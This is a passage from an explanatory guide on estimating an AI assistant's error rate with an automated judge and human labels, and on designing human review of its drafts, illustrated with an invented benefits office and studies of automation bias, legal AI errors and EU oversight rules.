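Chen and colleagues proved that, with large random samples and an imperfect judge, basic PPI is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen, and the best-tuned version of PPI is more precise still. They also tested the methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, using a tenth of the human votes (41 to 49 per pair) as labels. The 90% intervals for a model's share of wins averaged 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 with basic PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++. They did not include an estimate from the human votes alone. The ordinary formula gives an interval at most about 26 points wide for 41 votes, so these weak judges seem to have added no precision.

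An office that draws a fresh random sample should therefore use PPI++ and also report the estimate from the sample alone. If the two estimates differ substantially, the sample probably contained an unusual number of flagged answers, which the office can check directly.

### How many answers people must review

Kim starts from n*, the number of reviews the office would need without a judge, and calculates how many of them the judge can replace. The method uses a doubly robust estimate, which predicts a verdict for every answer and then corrects the predictions with the human verdicts, weighting each reviewed answer by one divided by its chance of selection. The estimate is valid if either the predictions or the selection chances are right. The office sets the selection chances, so a poor judge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Chen and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no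 verdicts, the best estimate of this kind is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples.

The saving depends on R², the squared correlation between the human and predicted verdicts. It is 0 if the judge is useless and 1 if its verdicts predict the officers' perfectly. If the judge grades N answers and officers review a share π of them, the precision matches n* plain reviews when

N/n* = 1 + (1 − R²)(1 − π)/π

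As the number of judge ratings (N) grows, the number of human reviews needed falls towards a floor of n* × (1 − R²). In Kim's example, where n* = 200 and R² = 0.70, 2,000 judge ratings reduce the number of human reviews needed to 65. The floor is 60, so even a million judge ratings would save at most five more reviews.

The office's judge is far less useful than that. Its R² is

e(1 − e)(c − f)² / (s(1 − s)) = 0.0384 × 0.5625 / 0.0736

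or about 0.29, so the judge saves at most 29% of the reviews. It may seem strange that a judge that is right about 94% of drafts predicts so little. But a program that passed every draft would be right about 96% of them and predict nothing. These are the approximate numbers of reviews needed for three margins when the judge has graded 20,000 drafts:

| Target margin, in percentage points | Reviews without the judge | Reviews with the judge |
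|---|---|---|
| ±2 | 370 | 260 |
| ±1.5 | 660 | 470 |
| ±1 | 1,480 | 1,070 |

Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many reviews, with or without the judge, so the office should decide what margin it needs before it buys a better judge. If it only wants to know whether the error rate is closer to 4% or 10%, a few hundred reviews are enough.

These calculations need a value of R² before the main study. Kim warns that a small or unrepresentative pilot can overestimate R², which would leave the office with too few reviews, and suggests planning with a deliberately low value. The warning matters most when errors are rare. A pilot of 100 random drafts would contain about four wrong answers, far too few to measure how well the judge predicts them.

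The office can also concentrate its reviews where the judge predicts poorly. Kim's example has two groups of 500 answers, with an R² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The target is again equivalent to 200 plain reviews. The smallest design that meets it takes 33 reviews from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in all. A design that takes 150 and 45 also meets the target but needs 195 reviews, more than twice as many.

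Most of that difference arises because the second design is poor. By Kim's formula, reviewing the same share of both groups would take about 101 reviews, so the best allocation saves only seven. The largest saving over equal shares in Kim's comparisons was 12.9%, for groups with an R² of 0.8 and 0.1. The formula assumes that verdicts vary equally in both groups, but in the office errors are much more common on hard topics, which is another reason to review more answers on those topics.

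### Finding the errors that the judge missed

Dividing the drafts into flagged and unflagged ones helps more. Reviewers already read all 1,600 flagged drafts and, if they make no mistakes, find 640 wrong. That is 3.2% of all drafts, and the true error rate cannot be lower. But these reviews cannot reveal how much higher it is:

| | Judge catches 80% of errors | Judge catches 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
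| Wrong drafts | 800 | 1,600 |
| Wrong drafts flagged | 640 | 640 |
| Right drafts flagged | 960 | 960 |
| Wrong drafts sent unread | 160 | 960 |
| True error rate | 4% | 8% |

The reviewers would see the same numbers in both cases, however carefully they read. Complaints would not supply the missing information, because a claimant who receives the wrong deadline may not know it is wrong. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the amount of banned content users saw and the number of confirmed user reports.

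The solution is for officers to label a random sample of the unflagged answers. A sample of 500 from the 18,400 would contain about four errors. The office then scales this up to all 18,400 to estimate the number of missed errors, and adds that to the 640 it has already found. The margin on the week's overall error rate is about ±0.7 points, half that of PPI++ with the same number of extra labels, because the flagged answers no longer contribute any sampling error. If the office did not already review its flags and had only 500 labels in total, the best split would be about 157 flagged answers and 343 unflagged ones, for a margin of ±1.1 points.

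With so few errors in the sample, a symmetrical margin is only a rough guide. A Wilson interval suits small counts better. If officers find four errors in the 500 answers, the share of unflagged answers that are wrong could plausibly be between 0.3% and 2.0%. That means about 57 to 375 missed errors a week, an overall error rate of 3.5% to 5.1%, and a catch rate of 63% to 92%. After four such weeks, with 16 errors in 2,000 answers, the range for missed errors would narrow to about 90 to 240 a week, provided the system had not changed.

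The office can find more errors per label by sampling answers that the judge scored just below the threshold more often than others. It must then weight the results so that the oversampling doesn't distort the estimated error rate. For example, *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) oversampled translations from Pali that its software ranked as risky, and 6.9% of the 3,000 sampled items had major errors. Weighting each risk group by its true size gave an estimate of 2.9% for the whole collection. A panel of language models supplied the labels, so neither figure is a human-verified error rate.

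Suppose 2,400 of the office's unflagged answers scored close to the threshold and the other 16,000 did not. Officers read one in 15 of the first group (160 answers) and one in 50 of the second (320 answers). They find seven errors in the first group and one in the second. Each error in the first group represents 15 errors and each in the second represents 50, so the estimate is 7 × 15 + 1 × 50, or 155 missed errors. Without weights, applying the sample's rate of eight errors in 480 answers to all 18,400 would give an estimate of 307.

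Pinterest's system applies the same idea to individual items. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, with a small constant added to the score so that no item has a zero chance. The estimate divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection. The system uses the risk score only to choose which items to sample, so an inaccurate score widens the margin of error but doesn't bias the estimate.

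Concentrating the sample too heavily on risky items makes the estimate less precise. In the office's example, finding a second error in the larger group would raise the estimate from 155 to 205. Dobi and colleagues found in simulations that precision fell sharply when they gave the risk score too much influence. They keep Pinterest's actual levels of banned content confidential, so outsiders cannot check the system's accuracy.

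### Reusing old labels

Labels are expensive, so an office will want to use a calibration set for months. Researchers disagree about whether this is safe, and the methods have different requirements.

Suppose the office labels 500 random answers in January, when 4% of drafts are wrong. By March the error rate has doubled to 8%, while the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate are unchanged. The flag rate is now 11%. Leaving out sampling error, the January labels lead to these estimates:

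| Method | Estimate for March |
|---|---|
| January's error rate, carried forward | 4% |
| PPI++ | 5.1% |
| Basic PPI | 7% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 8% |
| Flag rate without correction | 11% |

Rogan-Gladen was the least precise method with fresh labels, but it is the only one that gives the right answer here. It uses the old labels only to measure how the judge treats right and wrong answers. Both forms of PPI also assume that the old sample had the same mix of right and wrong answers as the new drafts. Lee and colleagues showed this in a simulation where half the test answers were right and the share of right answers in the calibration set ranged from 25% to 75%. Of the methods they compared, only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased.

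The estimate is reliable only if the judge's behaviour stays the same. Suppose the extra 800 errors in March instead all come from one outdated handbook page, and the judge misses every one because it relies on the same page. It flags the usual 640 wrong answers and 5% of the 18,400 right ones, which is 7.8% of all drafts. The Rogan-Gladen estimate of the error rate then falls to 3.7%, even though the number of errors has doubled.

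A milder problem arises when the judge works better on some topics than on others. Suppose it catches 95% of errors on easy questions and 70% on hard ones, with the error rates of 2% and 12% used earlier. If a fifth of the questions are hard, its overall catch rate is 80%. If that share doubles, the true error rate rises to 6%, but a correction that still uses the 80% catch rate gives 5.6%. Lee and colleagues suggest correcting each group separately and combining the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its method that allows the judge's error rates to differ between groups. However, this needs enough labels in every group, and it does not help with a new kind of error that no group contains.

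Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how an office's estimates can be affected when it reuses labels for one model's answers to evaluate another model. Fiedler, who works at the job site Indeed, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Two judges each read a model's reasoning, without its final answer, and decided whether it led to the correct choice. The answer key supplied the true verdicts. A third of the questions formed the calibration set, and the reused labels came only from Qwen's answers.

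On the biology questions Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 points. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
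| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

With the reused labels, the correction made the raw result worse and put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. This happened because Mistral Large rejected about 1% of Qwen's right answers but 25% of Gemma's, and the correction applied Qwen's 1% to both models. It therefore counted most of Gemma's wrongly rejected answers as real errors. Separate labels removed the false confidence, but the Rogan-Gladen intervals became too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead but made its lead about three times too large.

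The same thing could happen when the benefits office upgrades its assistant. Suppose the new version gets 3% of answers wrong instead of 4%, but writes longer answers, and the judge's false-alarm rate on them is 7% instead of 5%. The flag rate rises to 9.2%. With the old version's labels, the correction gives an error rate of 5.6%, and the office might cancel an upgrade that would have cut errors by a quarter. In general, the bias in the estimate is

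[e × (change in c) + (1 − e) × (change in f)] / (c − f)

where c and f in the denominator are the old values. When errors are rare, almost all the bias comes from the false-alarm rate.

Fiedler proposes two diagnostics. The first, J, is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, and shows whether the judge is good enough for any correction to be stable. The second, ΔJ, is the difference in J between the two models, and shows whether they can share labels. Both indicated problems in biology. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference was well away from zero.

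But reusing labels can mislead even when a comparison passes these checks. On the mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, with Gemma ahead by 0.3 points. J was between 0.40 and 0.67, and the intervals for ΔJ included zero. Yet the correction with reused labels put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Fiedler therefore treats the diagnostics as warnings, not as proof that a comparison is sound. The results come from two small models and one random split of the questions, so they show that reuse can fail badly but not how often.

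Lee and colleagues state that their result requires the judge to behave stably, and that an answer's length or style could upset this. Fiedler does not contradict their mathematics but questions whether an office can rely on that condition. Checking it uses up much of the saving in labelling. Officers would have to label about 1,820 right answers to measure the false-alarm rate to within one point, while measuring the error rate that precisely takes only 1,480 random answers. The benefits office would do better to label a fresh random sample each time, and to label each new version's answers separately before comparing it with the old one.

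## Organising human review that catches errors

The calculations so far assumed that the invented office's reviewers find every wrong answer among the 1,600 drafts that the judge flags each week, but real reviewers miss some. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when checking it oneself would have shown it to be wrong. Training reduces this bias less than one might hope, and how the office organises the work also affects how many errors get through.

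### How often people follow wrong advice

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

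In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, and the gap was 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. Since the errors affected only half the cases, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large.

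About 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Wrong advice misled some physicians, while others may have lacked the good advice that helped the control group. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't separate these two effects on the gap between the groups.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, compared people who had access to a chatbot with people working alone. In their first experiment, 359 participants answered seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some could ask a chatbot, which the researchers had set up to give either the right answer or the tempting one at random. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were also more confident than those working alone (77% against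 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But the 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot changed people's minds, because many would have chosen the tempting wrong answer without it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. That drop is an average over everyone with access to the chatbot, and they consulted it on only about half the puzzles.

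Some experts do better. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions, look at an AI's answer with its cited sources, and then answer again. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians changed 110 of their own answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. In the 48 cases where a physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time.

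*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which only 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. That is 0.2% of all readings, but 10% of the 120 in which the AI was wrong, the only ones where this harm could occur. The second figure is the better one for an office to monitor, because a low AI error rate alone can make the first look excellent.

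Evidence from ordinary clinical work is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that physicians' notes looked much the same whether or not a chatbot had prepared the consultation, which suggests that the physicians were not copying the chatbot's text. The comparison does not measure how many of the chatbot's mistakes they noticed.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Measured against the better of the two, the combination tended to do worse on tasks that involved making a decision and better on tasks that involved creating content. It also did better where people outperformed the AI, and worse where the AI outperformed people. Approving or rejecting a draft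 is a decision, so the benefits office cannot assume that adding a reviewer always helps. An officer will probably help most on unusual cases. On simple questions, where the assistant is right 98% of the time, an overconfident officer could replace correct answers with wrong ones. The office should count the errors that reviewers introduce as well as those they miss.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

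Errors were common in most of these experiments, but people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did.

Professionals also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added mammograms with known results to radiologists' everyday work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

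Searching an image is different from checking a paragraph against a handbook, so these percentages do not apply to the benefits office, though the effect probably runs in the same direction. If officers read all 20,000 drafts, one in 25 would be wrong, and they would spend most of the day approving good answers. Among the drafts the judge flags, two in five are wrong, so using the judge saves time and may keep reviewers more alert. That benefit shrinks as the assistant improves and more of the flags are false alarms.

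### Doubting, checking and relying

*Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates three things that researchers often treat as one: recognising that an answer may be wrong (skepticism), checking it against another source (verification) and using it in a decision (reliance). The paper is about consumers who ask a company's chatbot for advice, but the distinction applies equally to reviewers. A reviewer can doubt a draft and still approve it because the queue is long, or check it against a page that is itself out of date.

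People who know that an AI draft contained errors may still fail to check the corrected version. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a lawyer in Louisiana used the chatbot Claude to write a brief, and a law clerk found invented quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge then found seven more quotations that were invented or misrepresented, and fined the lawyer $1,000.

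The benefits office can record separately whether the officer marked the draft as doubtful, opened the handbook page, and approved the draft. Opening a page does not prove that the officer read it, but approving 50 drafts without opening a handbook page suggests that the officer is not checking them.

Approval rates can also show that reviewers are missing errors. If 640 of 1,600 flagged drafts are wrong, a reviewer who catches 70% of the errors and rejects no good drafts will approve 72%. A team that approves 95% rejects only 80 drafts, so it can have caught at most an eighth of the errors. To make this comparison, the office needs an independent estimate of how many flagged drafts are wrong. It should not set a target for rejections, because officers could meet it by rejecting good drafts.

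### Review that existed only on paper

Lawyers are responsible for what they file in court, so in principle a professional has checked every citation. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on AI-generated falsehoods, usually citations of cases that do not exist. It also includes some decisions where AI use was only alleged. The database listed 1,398 cases in early May 2026. By 10 October it listed 2,184, according to Vaquill, which sells legal data.

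Of these, 1,492 came from the United States. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. Vaquill counted 14 American entries involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October.

We cannot calculate an error rate from these numbers, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many false citations went unnoticed. A rising count could also reflect more use of AI or closer attention from judges. The growth may be slowing. Keckley (2026) reports in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* that the number of court cases with AI-generated errors fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The database's cumulative total can still rise when the quarterly number falls.

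The entries show that a duty to check does not ensure that anyone checks. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Judges have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal court order in Mississippi that cited a non-existent decision and attributed statements to fictitious people. A law clerk had used an AI tool, and the court said the draft should never have been entered on the record. In October 2026 an appeals court removed the judge from the case.

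Governments and consultants have also failed to catch such errors. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm completed a review of the Targeted Compliance Framework, Australia's system for penalising jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report contained apparently AI-generated errors, including references to non-existent academic work. An academic noticed them, and emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that a journalist passed on the concerns. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report to help the Australian government* (Paoli, 2025) reported that the firm would refund part of its fee.

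Deloitte apologised to the department in October (Deloitte, 2025). By then the department had replaced the report with a corrected version, and it published further corrections in February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The original had passed through two organisations that had good reason to check it. Looking up each reference would have taken a small part of the roughly six-month review.

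### Which answers wait for a person

The office first has to decide which drafts to hold for review. The judge's flags are a reasonable start, but the judge may do badly on the topics where mistakes do the most harm. The office could therefore hold every draft about appeals, whatever the judge's score. If claimants send 1,000 questions about appeals each week and the judge already flags 80 of those drafts, reviewing the other 920 at three minutes each will take an extra 46 hours a week.

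That is a heavy burden, and errors among the extra drafts will be rare, which makes them harder to spot. A fixed check that compares each deadline with the handbook may stop more of them. The office should reserve compulsory review for questions that need an officer's judgement, such as whether a claimant has a good reason for a late appeal. It should also continue to sample unflagged answers.

### What the reviewer sees first

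If an officer reads the draft first, its "60 days" may influence how they read the handbook. The officer can instead read the claimant's question and the handbook page, note the answer, and only then see the draft. Chanda and colleagues used this order, and their physicians resisted wrong advice more than half the time.

However, whether reviewers answer before or after seeing the AI's answer may matter less than it seems. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. Answering first also takes longer. The benefits office could have reviewers answer first on questions with a short answer, such as a deadline or a savings limit, and compare the results with ordinary review before extending the practice.

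Warnings can help if they are specific. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the verdicts of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial cannot show whether the benchmark figure or the case-by-case ratings helped, because it tested them together.

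The judge could also make matters worse by approving a wrong answer. In the benefits office, every draft in the queue already has a flag, so officers would learn nothing from a general warning. The judge should mark the sentence that may be wrong, and officers should still check the rest of the draft for errors the judge missed.

Explanations have a poor record of helping reviewers catch AI errors. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not restore their accuracy. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations can even increase trust in wrong recommendations. An office should not assume that asking the assistant to justify an answer will help an officer spot errors in it.

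### Time for each draft

People are less accurate when they are rushed. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest unlimited time. With the chatbot available, the timed group got 38.9% right and the untimed group 51.9%.

Extra time did not make people much more critical of the chatbot, though. Participants who consulted it followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time when under time pressure and 74.6% when not. If an office doubles the time for each draft, officers may still approve the same wrong answers. They need enough time to open the source and compare it with the draft, and a procedure that requires them to do so.

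The right amount of review time depends on the task. Three minutes may be plenty for a draft about a heating-grant deadline but too little for one that involves two benefits and a change of address. The office can time officers on a few hundred drafts of each kind and see when extra time stops helping them catch more errors. It should not judge reviewers by the number of drafts they clear, because they can clear drafts fastest by approving them.

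### Access to sources

Reviewers cannot check a draft without material that would show any errors in it. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people are more likely to defer to an AI's output when it is harder to check independently. The office should therefore put the relevant handbook page beside the draft, so that officers do not have to search for it.

But a citation can mislead as well as inform. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether each cited source supported the AI's answer, then compared their decisions:

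| Situation | Physician saw no supporting citation | Physician saw a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, AI right: physician adopted the right answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| Physician right at first, AI wrong: physician kept the right answer | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

When the AI gave a wrong answer that its citations seemed to support, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Trusting the citations was reasonable, since the AI was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters saw support and 65.8% of those where they did not. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers that appeared to have support may also have been on harder questions.

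Officers at the benefits office should therefore see more than the passage the assistant chose. A genuine paragraph about a 60-day limit will seem to support "You have 60 days to appeal" even if it concerns a different benefit. The screen should show the whole current page, with its heading and date, and ideally the result of a separate search. Officers could then select the sentence that settles the question. If they can't find one, they should not approve the draft.

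### Planted errors

None of this shows how many errors the office's own reviewers catch. A supervisor can measure that by slipping drafts with known errors into the queue and counting how many the officers reject. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

The planted drafts should be based on real mistakes found in earlier reviews, with personal details removed, because errors invented for a test may be too obvious. They should look like any other draft on the screen, and the software must prevent them from reaching a claimant whatever the officer decides. The supervisor should also plant some correct drafts, because otherwise an officer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

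Suppose the office plants 25 errors a week, which adds an hour and a quarter of reviewing. After four weeks, officers have caught 70 of 100. The 95% range for their catch rate is 60% to 78%, so they stop between about 390 and 500 of the 640 flagged errors each week. This is precise enough for planning but not for ranking individual officers, because each member of a team of four would have seen only 25 planted errors.

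The results can also help officers to improve. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) found that people missed rare targets because they demanded stronger evidence before reporting one. Several attempts to change this failed, but short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback worked. The benefit carried over into periods when targets were rare and people received no feedback. The office could start each shift with 10 practice drafts, half of them wrong, and show officers the right verdict after each.

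In the third experiment by Shaw and Nave, some participants received immediate feedback, 20 cents for each right answer and entry into a $20 lottery. Those who consulted the chatbot rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among those who had neither feedback nor rewards. Even with feedback and rewards, participants who consulted the chatbot still followed most of its wrong answers. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the feedback and how much from the money.

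### Rotation

Long stretches of reviewing are tedious, and tired reviewers may miss more errors, but the evidence for simple remedies is mixed. In the English breast-screening programme, two people read each mammogram. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms on Rates of Breast Cancer Detection* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of about 1.2 million women in which some second readers viewed the images in a different order from the first, so that the two would not be tired for the same images. There was no increase in the number of cancers detected.

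Rotation could also keep reviewers from trusting the assistant too much after a long run of good answers. In Dratsch's study, the first 10 suggestions were correct and were meant to build such trust in the radiologists. Rotation could also help officers keep the ability to write answers themselves, which they may lose if they only approve drafts. Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy in which physicians who regularly used AI became worse at working without it. The benefits office could have each officer spend part of the week answering claimants without the assistant. It should treat this as a sensible precaution and use the planted errors to test whether it helps.

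### Authority to reject or stop

The clerk in the Louisiana case found errors, but the lawyer could still file the brief without another check. In the benefits office, an officer's rejection should stop the draft automatically, and nobody should be able to release it without recording a reason. If the assistant rewrites a rejected draft, the new version should go back to an officer.

Reviewers also notice patterns that a single rejection doesn't show. An officer who finds the same wrong savings limit in three drafts should be able to hold every answer on that topic until someone has investigated. Managers worried about needless stoppages can limit the hold to a few hours unless a supervisor extends it. A short hold does less harm than sending hundreds of wrong answers while officers look for someone with permission to act. There is little comparative evidence on such powers, so the case for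 them rests mainly on common sense. Without them, a reviewer can find a serious fault and still be unable to prevent the harm.

### Staffing the queue

Reviewing 1,600 flagged drafts a week at three minutes each takes 80 hours. If no officer reviews for more than four hours a day, the office needs four reviewers and someone to cover absences. If reviewers catch 70% of the 640 flagged errors, they stop 448 of the week's 800 wrong answers. The other 352 reach claimants because a reviewer approved 192 of them and the judge never flagged the remaining 160. Review therefore reduces the share of wrong answers reaching claimants from 4% to about 1.8%.

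The office could spend its time differently. These alternatives are as invented as the office:

| Arrangement | Hours a week | Wrong answers stopped | Wrong answers sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged drafts only, reviewers catch 70% | 80 | 448 | 352 |
| Flagged drafts only, reviewers catch 80% | 80 | 512 | 288 |
| Judge flags 90% of wrong answers and 12% of right ones, reviewers catch 70% | 151 | 504 | 296 |
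| Two independent reviewers for each flagged draft, each catching 70% | 160 | 582 | 218 |
| Reviewers read every draft and catch 70% | 1,000 | 560 | 240 |
| Reviewers read every draft and catch 50% | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |

Raising the officers' catch rate in review from 70% to 80% stops more errors than making the judge more sensitive, which would also nearly double the review hours. Even if officers needed four minutes per draft to reach 80%, reviewing the queue would take only 107 hours.

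A second reviewer, like a second judge, helps most if the two make independent mistakes. The second must not see the first one's verdict, and the office must hold a draft when either objects. Both may still accept the same false but plausible citation, so 582 is optimistic. The last two rows show that if errors become so rare that officers reading every draft catch only half of them, the officers will stop fewer wrong answers than they did with the judge's help, at more than 12 times the cost.

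Staffing for an average week is also risky. If the assistant's error rate doubles to 8%, the judge will flag 2,200 drafts, which will take 110 hours to review. If only 80 hours are available, officers will have about 2.2 minutes for each draft just when more answers are wrong. The office should decide in advance whether drafts will wait or other staff will help, so that reviewers don't feel obliged to hurry. It should also tell claimants whose answers are delayed how to reach an officer about urgent deadlines.

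### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

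The high-risk category includes AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The list also includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. An assistant that only explains a handbook would probably fall outside the category. If the office let the assistant assess claims, the high-risk duties would probably apply, so the office should take legal advice before making that change.

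These rules were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 14 does not set a minimum catch rate. Its requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias also offers less protection than it suggests, since the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had 20 hours of training and still did worse with faulty advice. An organisation could buy a system with a stop button, train its staff and keep full records, and its reviewers could still miss most errors. Whether such oversight is "effective" will depend on how regulators and courts interpret the word. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch would be better evidence than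 a certificate of training.

### Does human oversight excuse bad systems?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such policies can do harm. He examined 41 policies and concluded that most people cannot perform the oversight expected of them. The policies then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer objections to an algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it. When something goes wrong, that person may take the blame for a decision that the agency and the developer largely shaped.

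Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives should then be able to review and reject the proposal. Before the assistant in the benefits office answers its first claimant, managers would have to show that officers catch enough errors, instead of promising that an officer will be "in the loop".

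One reply to Green is that oversight varies too much for such a general verdict. The dermatologists improved with AI even though it sometimes misled them, and the invented office's reviewers stop 448 errors a week despite missing 192. Removing the reviewers would leave claimants worse off. But this answers only part of Green's argument. He does not claim that reviewers never catch anything, and stopping 448 errors a week would be a poor reason to launch an assistant that should not have been answering those questions.

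Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, argues that oversight should be designed on the assumption that overseers are unreliable. His proposals include limited terms for overseers, collective decisions and outside scrutiny. The same reasoning supports planting errors and using second reviewers, because neither relies on one officer's diligence.

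Institutions may not catch errors any better than individuals do. The Deloitte report was an independent review of an automated system for penalising jobseekers, yet neither the consultants who wrote it nor the department that received it caught its invented references. Moving responsibility from individuals to institutions does not help if the institution's own review is only a formality. Green's demand for evidence still seems right, and it should apply to every level of review. If the benefits office's officers catch only 30% of planted errors on appeals, the office should stop the assistant from answering questions about appeals, however many people sign off its drafts.

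## Building the dashboard and setting alarms

The benefits office now regularly collects measurements, including officers' verdicts on sampled answers, the judge's flags and the planted errors that reviewers caught or missed. A dashboard puts these on one screen so that managers can see whether the assistant is getting worse. An alarm alerts them when a change is probably too large to be due to chance.

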